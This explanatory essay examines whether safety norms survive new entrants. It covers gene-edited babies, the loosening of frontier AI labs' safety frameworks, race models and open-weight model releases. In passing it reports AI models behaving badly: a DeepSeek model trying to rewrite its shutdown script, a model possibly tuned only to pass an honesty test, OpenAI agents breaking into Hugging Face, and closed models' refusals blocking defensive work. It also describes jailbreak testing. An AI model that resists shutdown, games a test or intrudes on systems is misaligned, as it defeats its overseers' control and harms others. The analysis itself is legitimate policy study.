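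In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, China, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV. The news broke on the eve of an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong, where he spoke. The summit's organisers condemned his work, as GEN reported in *CRISPR babies researcher He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences said the work violated "the consensus of the international scientific community", according to European Scientist's *Chinese scientists who gene edited babies jailed for three years*, and his university fired him.

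He Jiankui belonged to the scientific community, so distance from its norms is a poor explanation for what he did. According to Chemistry World, the court that tried him found that he and two colleagues had knowingly broken both China's regulations and ethical principles. Disapproval alone could not stop him. An ethics review might have, but he and his collaborators forged the documents for it.

In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. One colleague got two years and the other a suspended sentence, according to The Week's *China sentences 3 researchers involved in creating 1st gene-edited babies*. By then another mother had given birth to a third edited baby.

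Whether He Jiankui undid the norm against creating gene-edited babies depends on the norm's purpose. If it was meant to ensure that no such child was ever born, one breach defeated it. But if it was meant to stop the practice from becoming normal, it survived, as a norm against theft survives individual thefts. The condemnation and prison sentences may even have strengthened it.

### Why some of these norms held

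| Case | Who could break the norm | Who could stop them beforehand | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, spring 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Nobody, once Paris refused | Nothing |
| American fission papers, from 1940 | Physicists across the United States | Journal editors | Left it to scientists, then imposed wartime secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–5 | Molecular biologists in many countries | Colleagues at first, then funders | Turned the scientists' rules into conditions for funding |
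| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | An unknown number of researchers | Ethics reviewers, if nobody deceived them | Prosecuted the scientists afterwards |

The number of capable parties does not explain these outcomes by itself. Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing the crucial neutron experiment in early 1939, yet secrecy failed. The moratorium on recombinant DNA held, although far more laboratories could have broken it. The formula still holds, but r varied much more than N did. The French had strong reasons to publish and little confidence in the pact, so their chance of breaking it was far above 5 per cent.

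Control over something scientists needed made more difference, provided somebody used it before the breach. Editors could refuse to print a paper and the NIH could refuse a grant, whereas the Chinese court could act only after the babies were born. Its sentence may deter others in China. The Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Statement on Prison Term for "CRISPR Babies" Scientist He Jiankui* cites a warning, signed by more than 100 people and groups, that without enforceable bans, gene editing could become a runaway international competition.

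But national bans leave a version of the same problem because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the country that thinks most highly of a project is the one most likely to allow it. Journals and funders can control only people who need them. A company that releases an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and alter, needs neither an editor's approval nor a research grant.

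## What have new labs done to safety norms among AI developers?

Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, have no editor or funder who could stop them all. They largely write their own safety rules and rely on reputation to hold one another to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the incumbents because they adopted such rules early. The main Western entrants are Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, and Meta, which has done AI research for over a decade but came late to these norms.

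The established labs loosened their safety promises in 2025 and 2026. Competition among themselves explains this at least as well as the influence of the new labs' looser habits.

### Three norms with few penalties

Developers expect one another to publish a *safety framework*, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A company might promise to guard a model more closely against theft once the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, the same number as in its March edition.

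That left eight companies that had not fully kept their promise. Six, including Mistral, had published no framework, according to a list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

The twelve frameworks also vary in strength. All include safeguards for releasing a model, but only nine set conditions for halting a release, and only eight for halting development. The eight included those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded in July that all four companies had weakened or voided their promises to pause.

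Developers are also expected to publish safety test results when they release a model. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to report what it tested, what it found and why it decided to go ahead, though it may summarise or redact the details. Outsiders can easily see whether a report exists, but find it harder to judge whether it covers the right model. In February 2026 Google updated a mode of its Gemini 3 model called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that its existing evaluations still applied, and later that it had run more. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a report of its own. Gallagher infers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that users had probably had an unannounced new model for those seven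 days.

A third norm is to let outsiders test models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that companies use internally, through a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But outside testers need a company's permission, and the company pays some of them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their tests only after a period of broad internal use, too late to catch a danger that arose inside the company during that time.

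Critics enforce all three norms mainly through publicity. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create "reputational pressure", METR lists the companies without frameworks, and the Midas Project keeps a public record of alleged breaches. Few people refuse to deal with an offender. In the honesty condition, p is high for a missing framework, since anyone can notice one, but v − w is small. Even if its rivals disapprove, a developer can still raise money, hire researchers and sell to the public, unlike a diamond dealer expelled from the bourses.

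The law now enforces some safety norms. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $20 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum fine for one violation would equal about 26 minutes of revenue.

Some companies have also written separate documents for regulators. Gallagher judges Anthropic's to be much thinner than its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published one in May and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. A company that complies with a thin legal document may find it easier to dismiss criticism for breaking a stricter voluntary one. In Masten and Prüfer's model of merchants, courts similarly weakened the community's own punishments.

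### Entrants in the July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk testing and whistleblower protection. They relied on public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and on a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the six Western companies. The three Chinese companies scored between 0.47 and 0.88.

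| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C− | Yes |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | No |

Entrants clearly do worse on average, but they have not all moved in the same direction. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and adopted more of the incumbents' practices. It published a more detailed account of the threats it considers, started paying people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, and gave METR access. But the reviewers criticised it for enforcing a former employee's non-disparagement agreement and for backsliding, as incumbents had, on its promise to pause.

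xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version contained an unusually clear rule, that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model meant for coding. Gallagher replies that a model acting on its own, as coding models often do, is arguably more dangerous if it lies. xAI's next thinking model scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. That could mean xAI had made its model more honest, or only that it had learned to pass the test.

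Mistral came last. It had signed the Seoul pledge, so it almost certainly knew of the norm, but it now rejects part of the reasoning behind it. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download. It said that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. On Zimmermann and colleagues' account, disputing who should make the rules, as Mistral does, threatens a norm more than disputing which models a rule covers, as xAI did.

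The index is better at separating the top from the bottom than at ranking companies with similar scores. Neighbouring grades are about 0.3 points apart, and only 0.23 points separate xAI in seventh place from the company in fifth. The institute had also added two indicators since December, on harmful incidents and on military use. Reviewers marked xAI down heavily for reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors, so part of its fall may be due to the new indicators. OpenAI's lower grade means even less, because its score is 0.02 short of a C+ and the index's text still lists its grade as a C+.

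The experts could not check what companies told them, and a company that does good work in private looks the same as one that does nothing. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. Those concerns could make all the grades harsher, but they don't obviously explain why Meta rose while xAI fell.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now answered its survey, though hardly any had been interested at first. As chair, he has an interest in seeing the index as effective. But xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began, and shaming has little effect on a company that has stopped taking part.

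### How the incumbents loosened their promises

Anthropic made the most dramatic change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer promised to take the industry-wide measures alone.

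The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps that division and explains why. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix lists what the company will do in response to its rivals. The main duties concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

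- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

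None of these requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it keeps some duties whatever anyone else does. For example, it will maintain its protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

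The second duty is fragile because it applies only if every close rival can prove that it has contained the risk. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that the duty applies is 81 per cent with two rivals and 59 per cent with five. A new lab can therefore release Anthropic from this duty by getting close to the frontier without good evidence of its safety.

OpenAI had already given itself a similar option in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's, a condition OpenAI included to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

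This condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't stop the whole industry from getting less careful. If the worst developer's safeguards rate 4 out of 10 and everyone else's rate 9, the others could each drop to 5 and still be better than the worst. In principle, the condition about overall risk should block this, but each company would judge for itself how much risk it was adding.

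Google DeepMind's version is less explicit. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company writes that certain safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. When it decides whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release, it may also consider what is already available. It reasons that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards.

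That reasoning can become circular, since each company's release lowers the apparent risk of the next one. But the same revision also tightened some rules. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now starts managing some risks earlier and has raised its security standard against misuse.

The institute's reviewers thought clauses like these encourage a race to the bottom. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On that view, the leading incumbent influenced all the other developers.

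Making promises conditional has some merit, since the threat to stop cooperating can keep others honest. Anthropic's clauses could reward rivals for proving that their models are safe, because Anthropic would then have to match them. But carrying out the threat would hardly hurt the company it is meant to deter. Diamond dealers who boycott a cheat take away his business, whereas a developer that lowers its own safeguards mainly endangers the public. Lowering them in response to a rival resembles the contagious retaliation in Kandori's and Ellison's models, in which people who have met a cheat start cheating everyone else.

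### What an extra rival does to safety

The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Taking care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

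A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The letter e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each one chooses

s = μ / (ne)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

To see why, suppose that all the teams have chosen the same s, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount x. This raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains xse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(ne).

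Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. With μ at 2 and e at 1, teams are perfectly safe when there are two of them, but choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are four and 0.25 when there are eight. Friendlier relations can make up for the extra teams. If e falls to 0.5, teams are perfectly safe even when there are four.

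If every team can see how skilled the others are, however, adding a team changes the leader's safety only if it changes the leader's lead over the runner-up. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ (delta) is that lead. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would cut its own safety to overtake it. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3. An entrant in third place doesn't change that, but one in second place, 0.1 behind the leader, reduces it to 0.1.

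If each team knows only its own skill, c, it chooses a safety level of c / (1 + (n − 1)e), again up to 1. Adding teams can then raise safety, because the winner of a larger field tends to be more skilled and so chooses a higher safety level. With μ at 1 and e at only 0.05, going from two teams to five raises the winner's average safety from 0.63 to 0.69. With e at 1, the same change lowers it from 0.33 to 0.17. Extra competitors are therefore dangerous mainly when teams dislike each other winning.

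Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. Two fully hostile teams with μ at 1 choose a safety of 0.5 if they know nothing about anyone's skill, but the winner's safety averages only 0.33 if each team knows its own skill. This complicates the norm of publishing test results, because rivals can learn how close they are from the same report that critics use to check a company's safeguards. But customers try out new models, so rivals would learn a good deal without the reports.

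The model has a single race with a single winner, and nobody can punish a careless team. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead models a race with many rounds, in which careless developers can suffer setbacks or get caught. It finds that developers who ignore safety come out ahead when the race can be won quickly. It also finds that self-interest conflicts with the common good only under certain conditions, and that in some long races society would benefit if developers took more risks.

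In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled a race in which developers could choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, with penalties for anyone who broke it. These commitments led to good outcomes for society in all the short races they examined. The result depends on penalties, but either other developers or an institution could impose them, so it doesn't require a regulator. At present, a developer that breaks its safety framework faces bad publicity and perhaps a small fine.

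### What drove the retreat?

The timing only weakly supports the idea that new labs caused the decline. xAI and Mistral both started in 2023, the year the first framework appeared, and the number of frameworks grew from one to twelve while the two labs were becoming serious competitors. The first clear retreat was OpenAI's new clause in April 2025, before xAI had finished or broken its own framework. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, both labs were nearly three years old.

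This doesn't entirely clear the new labs. A company may loosen its rules because it expects careless rivals to catch up, just as a scientist may publish a dangerous discovery because she expects someone else will. Anthropic's stated fear of developers with the weakest protections fits this explanation well. xAI and Mistral are plausible examples of such developers, though Anthropic's policy doesn't name any.

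But in the race model, a lab that is far behind matters much less than a close rival, and Anthropic had two close rivals among the incumbents, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. Competition with those two incumbents would have been enough to create that pressure even if xAI and Mistral had never existed. The new labs probably added to the pressure but weren't its main source.

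The most direct evidence is for commercial pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company that admitted its model had crossed a threshold might have had to slow down at great expense. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result, though he was judging his own company.

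Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Companies could discard their policies for this reason even if no new labs entered the field. In the base case of the honesty condition, for example, a member of an unchanged group starts to cheat if the gain from cheating rises from 5 to 8.

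Government pressure is a less convincing explanation for the weaker promises to pause. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department stopped using them and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours. The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not about when to pause, although it came at about the same time as Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's deal also shows that an established lab can be as quick as a new one to take a customer that a rival has turned away.

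The government later moved to limit model releases. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Tegmark blames the companies for the earlier lack of firm rules. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law.

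The original promises were also easier to abandon than they looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change wrote that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The insider admitted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Readers had reason to take the promise at face value. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying".

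Whatever a company's reasons for retreating from a commitment, loose wording makes it easier, because critics can't point to a clear breach. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. A diamond bourse would have sent the dispute to its arbitrators, but AI developers have no equivalent, so OpenAI's own interpretation stood.

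## What do open-weight releases do to the restraint of other developers?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It held back the full version's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, in case people used the program to mass-produce fake news and spam. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines and alter it. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of the size, promised to release larger ones in stages, and hoped that other developers would copy its caution.

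Outsiders soon built their own versions of the full GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had one by June. He had meant to publish it but decided not to, because he thought developers should get used to holding back before someone built a truly dangerous model. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs. It had taken about $50,000 worth of computing, and they saw little point in withholding something that so many others could make. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

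OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months, but a model of that size was public after six. Leahy's restraint did not prolong the delay, because the norm worked only if everyone followed it, and two other students broke it. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so this episode can't show how much a six-month delay would help with a dangerous model.

### Why nobody can undo a release

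Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 when the Commerce Department ordered its suspension in June 2026, but nobody could have switched off GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published the same month. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards that fail and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these controls, because people can copy the weights and run them unmonitored.

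Legal terms are a weak restraint on how open-weight models are used. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

When people download a model's weights, they don't get the filters that the developer runs on its own servers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the developer's filters and 40 per cent of the time without them. If the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, that training does come with the weights, but users can often reverse it.

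Other developers can still punish a company that publishes a dangerous model, but only by making its next release less rewarding. A boycott stops a dishonest diamond dealer from cheating the same people again, but if developers boycotted Z.ai, every existing copy of GLM-5.2 would keep working. The threat of a boycott might deter a company from publishing a dangerous model in the first place, but it is unlikely to deter one whose customers chose it because its models are open.

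### How much time restraint buys

Suppose a developer withholds a dangerous ability for T months, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after L months. If each month's delay is worth b to the public, the restraint is worth about

b × min(T, L)

where min(T, L) is the smaller of the two numbers. If L is 5, withholding the ability for a year protects the public no longer than withholding it for five months, but the developer loses sales for the whole year.

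The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose a safeguard is worth building only if it protects the public for more than six months. A developer that cared only about the public would build it if an equivalent open-weight model were eight months away, but not if it were five months away.

AISI estimates that L has shrunk for hacking skills. In its tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5,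 which was almost seven months older.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the US lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The two institutes' figures deserve more weight than his because they come from tests. They agree closely on hacking, but AISI warns against applying its estimate to other abilities.

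In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen, and AISI did not know whether open models would follow as quickly. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, because the two organisations ran the test differently and Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's. But it suggests that an open developer nearly caught up with the April jump in about four months.

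The formula leaves out some of the benefits of restraint. Many people who would misuse a model lack the skill to remove its safeguards or the money to run a very large one, so a closed developer's refusals may still stop them after an open equivalent exists. L also depends partly on what closed developers do. If they keep their best models private, open developers have less to learn from, including outputs they might train on.

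### What GLM-5.2 would help with

A closed developer's refusals protect the public less if another model will help with the same request. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and gave it 30 hacking requests that plainly stated a malicious purpose. It then repeated the requests using the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times.

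GLM-5.2 behaved differently when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved building attacks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference from CAISI's results, since GLM-5.2 refused CAISI's requests when they stated a malicious purpose. CAISI also left the model's safeguards in place, so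 its tests understate what a determined user could get from GLM-5.2.

In June, refusals by American models still offered some protection. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, compared with 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 40.7 for GPT-5.5, so people whom the American models refused could get only less capable help from GLM-5.2. By August, Z.ai's new model had more than doubled GLM-5.2's score, so American refusals offered much less protection than before.

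### Kimi K3 and the July letter

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. Within a day it overtook Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to lead a well-known ranking of models that build web pages, The Wire China reported. It later scored 60 on a broad index of work tasks, compared with 63 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

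Kimi K3 was much weaker at the most dangerous kind of hacking. When the American and British institutes tested it together, it failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in about 20. An open model can therefore match the leaders at office work but be well behind them at attacking software, so L has to be measured separately for each ability.

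Officials in Washington reacted mainly to the model's general strength and its origin. The White House science adviser accused Moonshot of improperly training it on the outputs of American models, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory safety tests of the most advanced models. Many technology companies feared the government would restrict open-weight models altogether.

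On 24 July, dozens of companies signed a letter urging Washington not to do so. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) names the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories, along with OpenAI. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) adds Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The signatories argued that open systems help make advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable and widely available".

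Anthropic didn't sign because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He replied three days later that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models, tighter controls on chip exports, and action against Chinese companies that misused American models.

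Established developers are themselves divided. OpenAI signed the letter, although it had withheld GPT-2 seven years earlier and still sells mostly closed models. Meanwhile, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was lobbying for an independent regulator to vet models. Companies that signed can still object to particular releases. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the announcement of GLM-5.3.

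Both sides have financial reasons to exaggerate. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if its cheaper rivals had to leave the market, as Sacks and China Daily both pointed out. China Daily, a state newspaper, has a national industry to defend. Amodei's actual proposal would also require Anthropic to pass the same tests, though a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.

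### Openness as a rival norm

Many developers think that companies should publish their weights and disapprove of those that don't. By that norm, Moonshot behaved well and Anthropic behaved badly. A developer that safety researchers criticise for a release can expect praise and customers from supporters of openness, which weakens any informal punishment. The Kenyan families who thought that well water should be free were in a similar position.

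Supporters of open-weight releases have good reasons. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending private data to anyone, and no supplier can alter or withdraw the model later. Researchers can examine how the model works, and AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Open models can also cost less. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's longest simulated attacks cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

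Mistral objected to the safety index on the grounds that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone. This objection is harder to quantify, but it is serious, because a norm of withholding dangerous models leaves them under the control of whoever built them. Mandatory tests by an independent body would partly address it, since companies would no longer be the only judges of their own models.

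Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with several closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reported that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch this was overstated, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

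The Hugging Face case shows that blunt refusals can hurt defenders, but a closed developer could fix that by giving vetted security teams a more permissive model without also giving it to attackers. Papadatos's point about speed seems stronger when the defenders are hospitals and small businesses than when they are software companies that can repair a flaw for all their users at once.

The two norms conflict over models that are close to the best in a dangerous field, and there are fewer of these than the argument implies. Few people want to restrict a small open model that summarises documents, and Amodei himself has called open models a "public good", according to China Daily.

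### Releasing weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues proposed in July 2025 that developers should decide how openly to release each model based on how safe they can show it to be. They objected that developers had no common standard, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Two Chinese developers have since adopted parts of this approach.

Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, and says its models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. Early access could therefore help defenders repair some software before the weights are public. But when L is 4 to 7 months, two weeks lengthens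 the wait by only about a tenth. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control the model once the weights were public.

DeepSeek went further in a policy dated December 2026. It compares each new model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control:

- If the new model is weaker than the strongest open one, DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard checks.
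- If it matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release, and get approval from its ethics committee.
- If it matches or beats the leading closed models in any of the four areas, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis documents a sufficient margin of safety.

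DeepSeek also promises to test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service. This is an improvement because it tests the model as a malicious user would run it. Ranking each area separately prevents a moderate average score from hiding one dangerous skill.

The comparison with other models is a weakness because one company's careless release can loosen another company's rules, as it can under Google DeepMind's framework. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on hacking, the best open one scores 80, and DeepSeek has a model that scores 85, which needs the committee's approval. If a careless rival releases an open model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model drops into the lowest tier without becoming any safer.

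If closed developers withhold their strongest models, the best closed score that DeepSeek can measure stays lower, so more of DeepSeek's own models will reach the strictest tier. The closed developers' restraint might then have slightly more effect than the formula implies, as long as DeepSeek keeps to its policy.

Outsiders will find that hard to check because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from its own management, legal, product and other teams, and includes outside experts only when it thinks they are necessary. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubted whether companies would keep voluntary promises that conflicted with their commercial interests.

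The policy's status is also unclear. DeepSeek put the document on its website on the evening of 3 December, and Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported the next day that it was gone. The details are known from saved copies. The company may have removed the document to correct an error or because it reconsidered, and until it explains the removal, the policy shouldn't be taken as a firm commitment.

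### Might Chinese developers or Beijing limit openness?

Like DeepSeek and Z.ai, the Chinese developers Alibaba and Tencent have grown more cautious. Guancha reports that both recently announced they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer. These are early promises, but they are evidence against the idea that Chinese developers ignore the danger or reject the safety norm outright.

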